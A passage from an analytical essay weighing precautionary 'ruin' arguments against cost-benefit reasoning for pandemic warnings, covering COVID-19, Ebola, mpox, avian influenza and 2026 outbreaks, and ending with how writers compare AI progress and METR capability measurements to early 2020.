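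John Ioannidis based his own estimate on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. He adjusted this 1% death rate for the age of the American population and got 0.125%. He widened this to a range of 0.05% to 1%, because seven deaths are very few, some patients might still die and tourists differ from the general population. If the true rate was 0.05%, he argued, the virus was less deadly than seasonal flu and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He compared such a lockdown to an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat.

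His most quoted calculation assumes a fatality rate of 0.3% and infections in 1% of Americans. That gives about 10,000 deaths, few enough to pass unnoticed in a normal flu season. The fatality rate was a reasonable guess, but he gave no reason why the virus would stop after infecting 1% of the population. If it infected 60% of Americans, the share he used for his most pessimistic global scenario, the same fatality rate would give about 600,000 deaths.

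If 60% of 330 million Americans were infected, Ioannidis's range of fatality rates would mean between 99,000 and two million deaths. Under the rule, someone who put nine-to-one odds on the lowest rate against the highest would still expect about 290,000. The wide range supported his call for better data, but it was a poor reason to expect few deaths in the meantime. Ioannidis also asked whether the 68 American deaths recorded by 16 March would really grow to 680, 6,800, 68,000 and 680,000, or whether this was "bad science fiction". The total was close to 68,000 seven weeks later, and it eventually passed 680,000.

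Lipsitch (2020) replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He wrote that Ioannidis was "absolutely right" that the data were poor, but pointed out that the two main unknowns, the number of infections and the share that become severe, partly cancel out. Hospitals fill up according to the product of the two, which everyone could see in Wuhan and northern Italy. A thousand critical patients need the same number of beds whether they are 5% of 20,000 infected people or 0.5% of 200,000.

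The cancellation works only for the present. In a city of a million, an epidemic that has already infected 200,000 people can grow at most fivefold, while one that has infected 20,000 can grow fiftyfold. Lipsitch therefore had to argue separately that most people were still uninfected. With an R0 of about 2, nearly half the population has to be immune before an epidemic stops on its own. He estimated that countries that tested well had about twice as many infections as observed cases, which was far less than half the population. Transmission would therefore rise again whenever a country relaxed its measures. He also noted that demand for intensive care lags infections by about three weeks, so it would be too late to act once hospitals were full.

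Although Lipsitch was right about the decision in March, Ioannidis was right about several things that mattered afterwards. The published fatality rates were too high, and random testing of the population would have shown this sooner. Ioannidis also asked how long governments could keep up restrictions and how they would know whether the restrictions were doing more good than harm. Few governments had a plan for this, and Lipsitch had no good answer either. He saw only two options, long-term distancing or overwhelmed hospitals, although South Korea was already bringing its outbreak down with tracing and shorter, more limited measures.

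Ioannidis weakened his case by reasoning about lockdowns in a way he would not accept for the virus. He warned that they might lead to financial crisis, civil strife or war, and that "billions, not just millions, of lives" might eventually be at stake. He had no data for this worst case. He was using the argument from ruin against the restrictions, as Boudreaux later did.

### The dispute over forecasting

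In June 2020 Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in their paper on point forecasts for fat-tailed variables. They agreed that many forecasts had missed, but argued that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong to focus on a single number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom they quote, agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless", and added that forecasting a range of outcomes is very hard.

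They also argued that a forecast can prevent what it predicts. If a warning of 100,000 infections a day leads people to stay home and infections never reach that number, the warning may have been correct. This is a good reason not to judge warnings only by whether the predicted number occurred, but it also gives anyone whose prediction fails an excuse. A better test is to compare places that reacted with similar places that did not.

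The sharpest disagreement was about how to describe the risk. In another paper, Ioannidis and colleagues had compared the risk of dying from the virus for people under 65 with that of driving. In 17 of 24 badly affected places, it equalled the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied that car accidents are not contagious. Suppose that a disease and the roads each kill ten people today. In a month, the roads will still kill about ten people a day, but a disease whose deaths double every three days will kill about 10,000 a day. The comparison with driving is useful for showing how much lower the risk was for younger people in the first wave, but it can't be used to estimate the size of an uncontrolled epidemic.

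Ioannidis and his co-authors had a better point about the list of 72 historical epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used to measure the tail. They said that studying only large epidemics was selection bias, since tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed a couple of people each. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo answered that statisticians who study extremes leave out small events on purpose. That is the right method for estimating how bad large epidemics can get, but a government in January 2020 also needed to know q, the chance that an outbreak with 56 known deaths would become one. The list can't show whether q was 10% or 0.01%, because it leaves out the outbreaks that stayed small.

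Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo were more convincing on waiting for evidence. They warned against assuming that a decision should wait whenever more information is on the way. A passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should leave the plane while it is still on the ground. In the rule, waiting lowers e, because action averts less of the loss once the virus has spread, and waiting often raises C. More data are worth waiting for only if they are likely to change the decision before the virus has spread.

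### What the ruin argument added

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo themselves used cost comparisons. They defended the January note by arguing that "prevention is orders of magnitude cheaper than the cure", and offered to make the case without counting the value of human life. By July they recommended a short list of measures, chosen as a cost-benefit analyst would choose them: prevent superspreading events, quarantine travellers from far away, and look for cheap measures with large effects, such as masks.

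Their remaining objection to cost-benefit analysis, narrower than the one in the note, was that it fails where averages are unreliable, as they are for losses with a very fat tail. This is a real difficulty, but in January it cast doubt only on a finding against acting. An official who caps L at $3.8 trillion leaves out all the worse outcomes and so underestimates the benefit of acting. If the benefit exceeds the cost with the cap, it also does without it. A finding in favor of acting can mislead only if the measure itself could be catastrophic, as Ioannidis feared long lockdowns could be.

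Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite Dutch sea defences as an example of planning for extremes, but the defences also show that such planning is compatible with cost-benefit reasoning. After the flood of 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high the dykes should be by adding the cost of building them to the expected damage from floods and finding the height that minimised the total.

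The British economist John Kay, in *Coronavirus*, has a more basic objection. He thinks it misleading to describe catastrophic pandemics in terms of probabilities at all, although he also wrote, before the outbreak, that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that does not yet exist. The threshold form of the rule partly meets this objection, since users need only judge whether a pandemic is more likely than a stated figure. Someone who refuses to say whether the chance is above one in a thousand will struggle to decide anything. Current advice from health economists is close to this middle position. Sharma and colleagues, in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, recommend timely containment based on the available evidence, while acknowledging that economic evaluations remain limited.

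The two methods would have given different answers only if the probability of catastrophe was very small. Navarro's worst case implies a cost of $10.5 million per death. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed every American would cost about $3,500 trillion, and a one-month travel ban certain to prevent it would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above about one in 1.2 million. If the ban averted only 1% of the loss, the threshold would be about one in 12,000. Below these thresholds, only the ruin argument still requires action, but nobody in January 2020 could have distinguished such small chances from zero.

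In January, then, the ruin argument gave the same answer as a competent calculation, with the practical advantage of needing fewer numbers. It is easier to dismiss an estimate than a rule that forbids waiting for proof, as the reader who cut three million deaths to 30,000 showed. A government can also follow such a rule when it has no economists at hand, or when its officials distrust the one who did the calculation.

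But governments needed the missing numbers for their next decisions. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb gave no value for e, so a minister could not use their argument to choose between closing the border to one country and quarantining everyone, or between spending the next $3 billion on a longer ban and spending it on masks. By March, when governments were choosing between national lockdowns of different lengths, both the costs and the possible savings ran to trillions of dollars, and they had to estimate each to know which was larger.

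## The same warning in other outbreaks, and what one correct warning shows

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb were right to raise the alarm in January 2020. We also have to look at outbreaks that ended differently to find out whether their reasoning can be used to identify dangerous ones. Taleb and Bar-Yam had applied the same reasoning to one such outbreak more than five years earlier.

### Ebola in 2014

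The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed about 1,900 people by early September 2014, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through body fluids, not through the air, and kills around half of the people who catch it.

Bar-Yam told the technology magazine Motherboard that in his model of a connected world, even a little long-range travel eventually drives a pathogen's hosts to extinction. He had given WHO the same warning in a lecture that January. He proposed one-way transport that would let health workers into the outbreak region but not out. Korean Air had just stopped flying to Nairobi, thousands of miles from the outbreak, and critics called this an overreaction. In the press release *How the latest Ebola strain may escape to kill again another day* (2014), Bar-Yam's New England Complex Systems Institute defended the airlines' "de facto quarantine" as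 correct.

Taleb objected to people who told Americans to worry about cancer instead of Ebola. He called the comparison "the empiricism of the idiots" because cancer rates are stable, while Ebola cases were doubling every 20 days. "If you have to overreact about something, this is the place to overreact," he said in Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb*. He wanted governments to restrict travel in the three affected countries, where he thought it would do the most good.

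Bar-Yam's most detailed argument is about the United States. In October a doctor who had treated patients in Guinea travelled around New York the day before he fell ill. Several states then ordered 21-day quarantines for returning health workers. Federal health officials objected that Ebola patients are not contagious before they have symptoms, so monitoring was enough. Bar-Yam (2014), in *Why are public health authorities not concerned about Ebola in the US?*, replied that monitoring was safe only if the number of people each patient infects has a thin tail. If that number follows a thin-tailed Poisson distribution with an average of two, the chance that one patient infects 20 or more people is below one in ten trillion. In the fat-tailed curve he drew for comparison, it is one in 100. He did not fit this curve to Ebola data, and wrote that the real numbers might be higher or lower.

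He gave the example of a restaurant worker who catches Ebola from a stranger, takes a painkiller and goes to work. Hospitals would not suspect Ebola in someone who had never been to Africa. One patient in Dallas had already had more than 100 possible contacts, so 100 patients might mean tracing 10,000 people. Bar-Yam accepted that the New York doctor had most likely infected nobody. He also used a more ordinary standard than ruin, multiplying the chance that a returning worker is infected by the chance that an infected worker passes the disease on, and suggested keeping the product below a limit such as one in 10 or one in 100.

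The United States did not have a large outbreak. PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, counted two imported cases, two infections caught in the country and one death, and found no sustained spread. West Africa had more than 28,000 recorded cases and 11,000 deaths by 2016. Seven other countries, including the United States, had 36 cases between them.

Taleb's call for urgent action at the source holds up well. The region had recorded nearly 14,000 cases by the end of October 2014, and if that number had doubled every 20 days, it would have passed a billion within a year. Instead the total doubled only about once more, as treatment beds, safe burials, contact tracing and changes in people's behaviour took effect. Restrictions on movement had a mixed record. In August, Liberia sealed off West Point, a crowded district of its capital, but residents clashed with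 soldiers and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

Bar-Yam's doubts about contact tracing in big cities were less well supported. In July an infected traveller had flown to Lagos, a city of about 20 million people. Nigerian officials followed nearly 900 contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases and eight deaths. WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October, two weeks before the date on Bar-Yam's paper.

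American officials had been overconfident too. The two nurses who caught Ebola in Dallas had followed the official guidelines, according to The New Atlantis (2015). The guidelines called for surgical masks but not respirators, and officials tightened them only after the nurses fell ill. The New Atlantis criticised health agencies for guarding only against dangers they considered proven.

When Bar-Yam suggested in 2016 that cancelled flights had kept Ebola from spreading further, he added that unless that connection was clear, the officials who had played down the danger "might seem to be vindicated". The cancellations probably did reduce the number of exported cases. But at least five infected people still took commercial flights to other countries, one each to Nigeria, Britain and Italy and two to the United States. Their arrivals led to 21 further infections, 19 of them in Nigeria, and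 officials contained every outbreak. The cancellations may explain why so few infected people arrived, but not why containment worked each time.

But five successes are not many. If containment fails one time in ten, officials have a 59% chance of stopping five out of five outbreaks, but only a 21% chance of stopping fifteen out of fifteen. Bar-Yam's explanation could therefore be right, even though Nigeria's success counts against his view of tracing.

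### Mpox, avian influenza and the outbreaks of 2026

After COVID-19, Bar-Yam co-founded the World Health Network, a group of scientists and citizens that campaigns for stronger action against infectious diseases. On 22 June 2022 the network declared mpox, then called monkeypox, a pandemic, counting 3,417 confirmed cases in 58 countries (World Health Network, 2022). It urged health authorities to apply the precautionary principle, according to Armedia's *The World Health Network Declares Monkeypox a Pandemic* (2022). ASIS International's *WHO Declares Monkeypox Outbreak a ‘Public Health Emergency of International Concern’* (2022) reports that WHO declared an emergency a month later, with 16,000 cases in 75 countries and five deaths.

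The network's advice was nevertheless quite different from the note's. Bar-Yam asked for public information, testing and contact tracing "with very few quarantines" (quoted in eHotelier, 2022). In its declaration, the network did not ask for travel limits, and said that tracing and finding cases could probably stop the outbreak. This was reasonable for a disease that spreads mostly through close contact and causes a visible rash. But it depended on a judgement about how the virus spreads, and in January 2020 Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb had wanted restrictions because they distrusted such judgements about a new virus.

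In August the World Health Network (2022) reported more than 24,000 mpox cases, almost four times as many as a month earlier. Nearly all the early patients had been men who have sex with men, and Bar-Yam warned that the virus was shifting to the wider population. An epidemiologist had judged in the World Economic Forum's *Could monkeypox become a global pandemic?* (2022) that a global catastrophe was very unlikely even if the virus became pandemic. New cases fell after peaking in August, and men remained the great majority of patients. By the time WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The network was right that mpox would spread widely but wrong that it was shifting to the wider population. Vaccination, immunity and more cautious sexual behaviour among the men most at risk seem to have been enough to curb the outbreak.

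The network's warning about avian influenza is harder to judge. World Health Network's *Global Considerations for H5N1*, last reviewed in January 2025, calls the virus "a clear and present threat" and recommends that countries prepare for severe disease that spreads between people. Its proposed measures include vaccines for farm workers, closer surveillance and, possibly, temporary trade restrictions. By February 2026 the United States had recorded 71 human cases of H5 influenza and two deaths, with no spread between people, according to Vesti.bg's *Експерти предупреждават за три вируса, които могат да се превърнат в пандемии* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. But the virus has kept spreading among mammals. Davis (2026), in *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks*, reports infections on an American mink farm and preliminary evidence of the first transmission from a cat to a person.

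In May 2026 Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius. *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak Highlights Need for Effective Response and International Coordination* (2026), from Bar-Yam's network, counts at least eleven cases and three deaths by 12 May and puts the fatality rate at 20% to 40%. In a letter to WHO, Bar-Yam (2026) asked it, among other things, to recommend putting disinfectant in toilets before flushing. Carmo (2026) reports in *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not ‘another COVID’, WHO says* that WHO rated the global risk as low and said this was "not the start of another COVID pandemic". By late May nobody had died of it since 2 May, according to The Progress Network's *Ebola Relief*.

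By then, a much larger Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had caused more than 200 suspected deaths, and WHO had declared an emergency on 17 May. CIDRAP's *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests* supports the note's concern with movement, though a finding that travel spread the disease doesn't show which travel limits would have stopped it.

### The note's criteria in the first weeks of other outbreaks

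Norman and colleagues meant their advice to cover "current and potential pandemic outbreaks", but they did not define a potential pandemic. The table uses a fairly literal reading of the advice, in which governments restrict travel when a pathogen is new or behaving in a new way, spreads between people, has crossed a border or could easily do so, and has properties that nobody has measured.

| Outbreak | Known in the first weeks | Restrictions under the note? | What happened | Did ordinary measures suffice? |
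|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Severe pneumonia of unknown cause in several countries; many hospital staff ill | Yes | Over 8,000 infections and nearly 800 deaths in 26 countries | Yes, with quarantine and some advice against travel |
| Influenza, 2009 | New strain in Mexico and the United States; deaths among young adults | Yes | Spread worldwide; over 280,000 deaths in the first year | Did not stop it, but most cases were mild |
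| MERS, 2012 | Two severe cases linked to the Gulf; no proven spread between people | Unclear | About 2,600 cases and over 900 deaths since 2012 | Yes |
| Ebola, 2014 | 49 cases and 29 deaths in Guinea | Yes | Over 11,000 deaths, nearly all in three countries | Only after help arrived on a large scale |
| Zika, 2015 | Known mosquito-borne virus, new to Brazil; apparently mild | Probably not | Spread across the Americas; thousands of babies with brain damage | No; it declined mainly as people became immune |
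| Mpox, 2022 | About 90 cases in 12 countries outside its usual range; no deaths | Yes | About 140 deaths in the first year | Largely, with vaccination |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 2,014 cases and 56 deaths, mostly in China | Yes | About 22 million excess deaths through 2023 | No |

The SARS total comes from Chatham House, and the 2009 influenza toll comes from *Strokovnjak za nalezljive bolezni opozarja*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. On this reading, the note calls for restrictions in five of the seven outbreaks, and only one of those five became a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19.

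The other four outbreaks were not all harmless. Travel limits might have helped in 2009, but the new influenza had already spread in two countries before anyone identified it. Air travel to Mexico fell by about 40% that spring, which by the delay formula used earlier would slow the spread by less than one doubling time. SARS was easier to stop because patients were most contagious when they were seriously ill, usually in hospital, where staff could isolate them. Officials took some weeks to learn this, and until then they could not have known that isolation would be enough.

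Zika supports the note's concern about unmeasured properties. It looked mild until doctors in Brazil noticed a rise in babies born with small heads, months after the first confirmed infections. A government that restricted travel only for visibly deadly diseases would not have acted during those months. HIV is a more serious case, and a rule about the early stages of an outbreak could not have helped, because nobody noticed the virus for decades. American doctors first described AIDS in 1981, in five patients in Los Angeles, and HIV has since killed more than 40 million people.

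How often governments would have to act depends on which outbreaks qualify. In February 2020 the physician Kuppalli and a co-author listed eight important emergences in 40 years, from HIV to Zika, or one every five years. BEACON, an outbreak monitoring system at Boston University, reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). Most of those would not meet the note's criteria, but Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb did not define which outbreaks would.

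### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments, published in 1988 as *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They described decisions about medical treatment or gambles to students, who then rated the quality of the decision-maker's thinking. The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had at the time.

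In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but carried an 8% risk of death. On average the operation adds 3.8 years of life, since a 92% chance of gaining five years adds 4.6 years and an 8% chance of losing ten subtracts 0.8. Students rated the decision to operate more favourably when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that the result should not affect their ratings, but it did. In the gambles, even the result of the option the person had turned down changed the ratings.

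The bias can make a warning look better or worse than it deserves. A reader who knows about the pandemic will find the note wiser than if the virus had died out in March. Someone who knows that Ebola caused only four cases in the United States may judge Bar-Yam's 2014 paper too harshly. The radiologist Saurabh Jha makes a similar point in The Health Care Blog's *Why Doctors (And Everybody Else) Should Read Books by Nassim Taleb*, arguing that the experts who dismissed Ebola were wrong "despite being right". By the same standard, a warning can prove correct even if the reasoning behind it was bad.

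Outcomes are still some evidence of how well people reason, since those who reason well should be right more often than those who reason badly. How much we learn from one outcome depends on how differently good and bad reasoning would have performed in that case.

### How much the 2020 success shows

A warning might come from a selective method or a blanket one. The selective method raises an alarm in 95% of the outbreaks that become catastrophes and in 10% of those that do not. The blanket method raises an alarm in every catastrophe, but also in 90% of the fast-spreading outbreaks that do not become catastrophes. These probabilities are illustrative, as is the assumption that an observer initially considers the two methods equally likely to have produced a warning.

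By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probability of what happened under one method to its probability under the other. This ratio is 0.95 to 1 for a correct alarm, 0.10 to 0.90 (one to nine) for an alarm in a quiet outbreak, and 0.90 to 0.10 (nine to one) for silence in a quiet outbreak.

| What the observer has seen | Chance that the method is selective |
|---|---|
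| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A correct alarm | 49% |
| A correct alarm and one false alarm | 9.5% |
| A correct alarm and two false alarms | 1.2% |
| A correct alarm and silence in one quiet outbreak | 90% |

The correct alarm does little to distinguish the two methods, because both would have produced it. Outbreaks that stayed small are more informative, because the methods would respond to them differently. An observer who is initially 90% confident that the method is selective drops to about 9.5% after one correct alarm and two false ones.

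The actual record of Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb is messier. Bar-Yam's warning about an American Ebola outbreak resembles a false alarm, but Taleb was right about the need to act in West Africa. The mpox alarm came with a request for ordinary measures, so if it was a mistake, it was a much smaller one. None of the three promised to comment on every outbreak, so their silence about a disease doesn't show that they judged it safe. The note's own criteria are clearer evidence, because they would have justified travel restrictions against SARS, the 2009 influenza and mpox, just as the blanket method would.

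Norman and colleagues might accept this, but it affects what an official should conclude from an alarm. If one in 20 fast-spreading outbreaks becomes a catastrophe, an alarm from the selective method should raise the official's estimate of that chance from 5% to 33%, while one from the blanket method should raise it only to 5.5%. By the expected-cost rule, a 5.5% chance can easily justify a cheap travel ban. A month-long national shutdown that averts half the loss needs a chance above about 9%, so only the selective alarm would justify it.

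Taleb has a related argument about Ebola. If we read that two billion people had suddenly died, he writes, Ebola would be a far more likely cause than smoking, diabetes or people getting tangled in their bedsheets. This is true and a good reason not to compare Ebola with bedsheets. But Taleb is reasoning from the deaths back to their cause, whereas an official facing an outbreak has to judge how likely it is to kill two billion people. Almost no contagious disease causes a disaster of that size, even though almost every such disaster could come from one.

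### When false alarms are worth their price

Defenders of the note can reply that its rule is meant to allow false alarms, because missing a real danger can be far worse. Jha imagines a billionaire who pays hikers $10 for each rock they lift in rattlesnake country. A hiker who wrongly fears a snake loses $10, but one who wrongly assumes there is none may die. Taleb similarly argues that people facing uncertainty should take "the most paranoid route", because the evidence comes after the disaster.

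This reply works only if responding to each alarm costs little. Suppose, using the American figures from January 2020, that a government responds to 20 alarms and only one is real. Twenty one-month travel bans cost $58 billion, so they pay for themselves if the one useful ban averts 1.5% of a $3.8 trillion loss. If each ban lasts a year, the total cost is $692 billion and the useful ban has to avert 18% of the loss. Twenty month-long national shutdowns cost $3.6 trillion, so the useful one would have to avert about 95%. Restrictions that last too long or go too far can therefore cancel out the benefit of acting early.

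The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. In an earlier post on The Health Care Blog, *The Antifragile CDC*, Jha listed the harms of overreacting to Ebola as embarrassment, Americans appearing parochial and unfair treatment of Africans. Later in the post he raised a more serious problem, asking how medical staff would reach West Africa if governments banned flights. WHO had made the same objection to the airlines. Bar-Yam's one-way system would have let volunteers in, but fewer people volunteer when they don't know how they will get home. Even a 21-day quarantine turns a four-week posting into a seven-week absence. If such restrictions reduce the number of staff treating patients at the source, they could cause more exported cases than they prevent.

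Alarm can also obstruct research. Schneier (2014) noted in *The Risk of Unfounded Ebola Fears* that Louisiana had barred researchers who had recently been in the affected countries from attending a tropical medicine conference.

People also have to take the next alarm seriously. If each false alarm persuades a tenth of those who still comply to ignore the next one, only about 35% of those who complied at first will still do so after ten. A restriction that is really needed will then achieve much less. Experience of SARS made Taiwan and Singapore quicker to act in 2020, but SARS had killed people there. A warning followed by no harm may make people slower to act.

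The United States had an unusually clear false alarm in 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza that officials thought might resemble the strain of 1918. The government vaccinated about 45 million people but stopped the campaign that December, after several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic followed. Preparing the vaccine was sensible, but the government could have stored it until the virus appeared elsewhere, which would have kept most of the protection at much less risk.

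### Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

When a government imposes restrictions and no disaster follows, either the restrictions worked or the danger was never there. The more effective the restrictions would be against a real danger, the harder it is to tell which. If an outbreak has a 10% chance of being dangerous and restrictions stop 90% of dangerous outbreaks, seeing no disaster lowers the chance that the outbreak was dangerous only to 9.1%. Without restrictions, if 90% of dangerous outbreaks would have become disasters by then, seeing no disaster lowers it to 1.1%.

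Other evidence can often show whether precautions prevented a disaster. Each SARS patient infected around three others on average before hospitals improved their precautions, and fewer than one once patients were isolated quickly. The virus could clearly have caused a large epidemic, so these measures prevented a disaster. The 1976 influenza had disappeared by the spring, months before the first vaccinations in October, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it.

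The cancelled Ebola flights fall between these cases. Researchers could test Bar-Yam's explanation by comparing how many infected travellers arrived from places that kept their flights with how many arrived from places that lost them, and then looking at what happened after each arrival. The five known arrivals by air suggest that rich countries and well-organised poorer ones could usually contain Ebola. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if an infected traveller had reached a large city with few doctors and no contact tracers.

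A government can make the comparison easier by writing down, before it acts, what it expects to happen with and without the restrictions. For example, it might expect 50 imported cases without a travel ban and five with one. It can observe only what happens under the policy it chooses, but it can still check the assumptions behind the warning, such as the estimated number of infected travellers, by testing arriving passengers.

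### "If not from this event, then one in the future"

The note's claim that failing to reduce mobility will "eventually cost everything" cannot be checked in this way, because Norman and colleagues give no date, number of outbreaks or probability. Nobody could record its complete fulfilment, since nobody would survive it. A terrible pandemic would count in the claim's favour, but a mild one would not refute it, because the prediction could still come true in a later outbreak.

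Russian roulette, the favourite comparison of Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, only partly supports the claim. A player learns little about the gun from surviving one pull of the trigger. A player who survives 100 pulls should stop believing that one chamber in six holds a bullet, because if it did, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 80 million. Repeated survival is evidence about the risk, but it can never show that the risk is zero.

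If n independent outbreaks pass without ruin, and each carried the same risk, the highest risk compatible with the record at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the eight emergences on Kuppalli's list, this gives a limit of 31% per outbreak, which rules out very little. For the 72 large epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb compiled, the limit is 4%. Lowering it to one in 10,000, the example in the 2014 paper, would take about 30,000 outbreaks of the relevant kind. Even these limits are somewhat too low, because only survivors can look back at a record, and older outbreaks happened in a less connected world.

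The prediction of eventual ruin is therefore practically impossible to refute. This does not make it false or meaningless, but the 2020 pandemic could not confirm it, because people who rejected it also expected pandemics to continue. Some of the supporting claims can be tested, such as the claim that the tail grows fatter as travel increases. Bar-Yam's statement in August 2022 that mpox was shifting to the wider population could also be tested, and it turned out to be wrong.

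Warnings about avian influenza can be tested in a similar way if they include a yearly probability. The H5N1 strain first infected people in 1997 and has not caused a human pandemic in the 29 years since. By the same formula, the yearly chance of one is probably below 10%, if the risk has been constant. That is good reason to reconsider an estimate of 20%, but not one of 2%. Even at 2% a year, a pandemic within the next 35 years is about as likely as not.

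## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions of the argument

By 2026, writers often compared the situation with artificial intelligence to the weeks before the pandemic. They recalled that a few people were alarmed in early 2020 while most were not, and suggested that the same thing was happening with AI. They drew very different lessons from the comparison, and few argued from ruin as Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb did.

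### How writers on AI use early 2020

In the first months of the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) compared it to a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy gradually. Under the definition she uses, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so this takeoff is slow only compared with faster ones.

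If advanced AI arrives gradually, governments should be able to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 gave them all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build up testing, but most did neither. She later added that Canada and Britain banned travel because of Omicron when it was already spreading there. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice.

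Her argument relies on institutions having been slow, and it would apply equally to a danger that could never cause extinction. Its main weakness is the difference in timescale. Most governments took about two months to act in 2020, while a slow AI takeoff would give them years. But they might have nothing like overflowing hospitals to force a decision.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, argues from rapid growth in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He asks readers to think back to February 2020 and writes that AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase. His evidence comes mostly from his own work, in which he describes an app to an AI model, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product. He warns about jobs, and advises readers to save money, pay for the best models and practise with them for an hour a day. He does not argue from ruin, and his advice is almost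 the opposite of that given by Norman and colleagues, since he wants people to increase their exposure rather than reduce it.

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón reports that over 70 million people read the essay and objects that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation and purchasing decisions. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) contrasts gradual effects in particular industries with a virus that threatened everyone at once. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, calls the comparison "fundamentally wrong" but accepts that AI is advancing fast. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, also accept the advance but call Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible. These objections are reasonable against a forecast about jobs but weaker against a warning of catastrophe, because slow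 purchasing does not limit what an AI system can do on its developer's own computers.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, relies on growth and on who has been right so far. He contrasts Ed Zitron, a sceptic who got 25 of 26 predictions wrong by one engineer's count, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Picking one bad forecaster and one good one in hindsight exaggerates the difference between the two camps. These predictions were also about what AI would be able to do, so they are much weaker evidence for *AI 2027*, a later scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, in which an AI kills most of humanity in 2030.

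Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He thinks institutions overreacted to worst-case models and let emergency measures become long-term policy, and he expects them to do the same with AI. He and Krakovna both distrust institutions, and there is some support for each view, since most governments were slow to act in early 2020 and some were slow to lift emergency measures in 2021.

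None of these arguments uses the January 2020 note. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), comes closest to its reasoning but quotes Taleb's *The Black Swan* instead. The note's diagnosis therefore has to be checked against AI one condition at a time.

### What there is to measure

On 26 January 2020 officials knew of 2,014 confirmed cases and had a rough doubling time and a long history of pandemics to draw on. For AI, the closest equivalent to a doubling time comes from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* lists time horizons of 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. He writes that capabilities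 are doubling every three months, but his figures up to 2025 rise about ninefold a year, or double roughly every four months.

The trend has become harder to measure as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model's position relative to the trend also depends on the success rate required. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate but on it or slightly below at 80%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used the time horizon for their own forecasts, admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon would allow an AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would.

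A newer measurement of the pace of AI development comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

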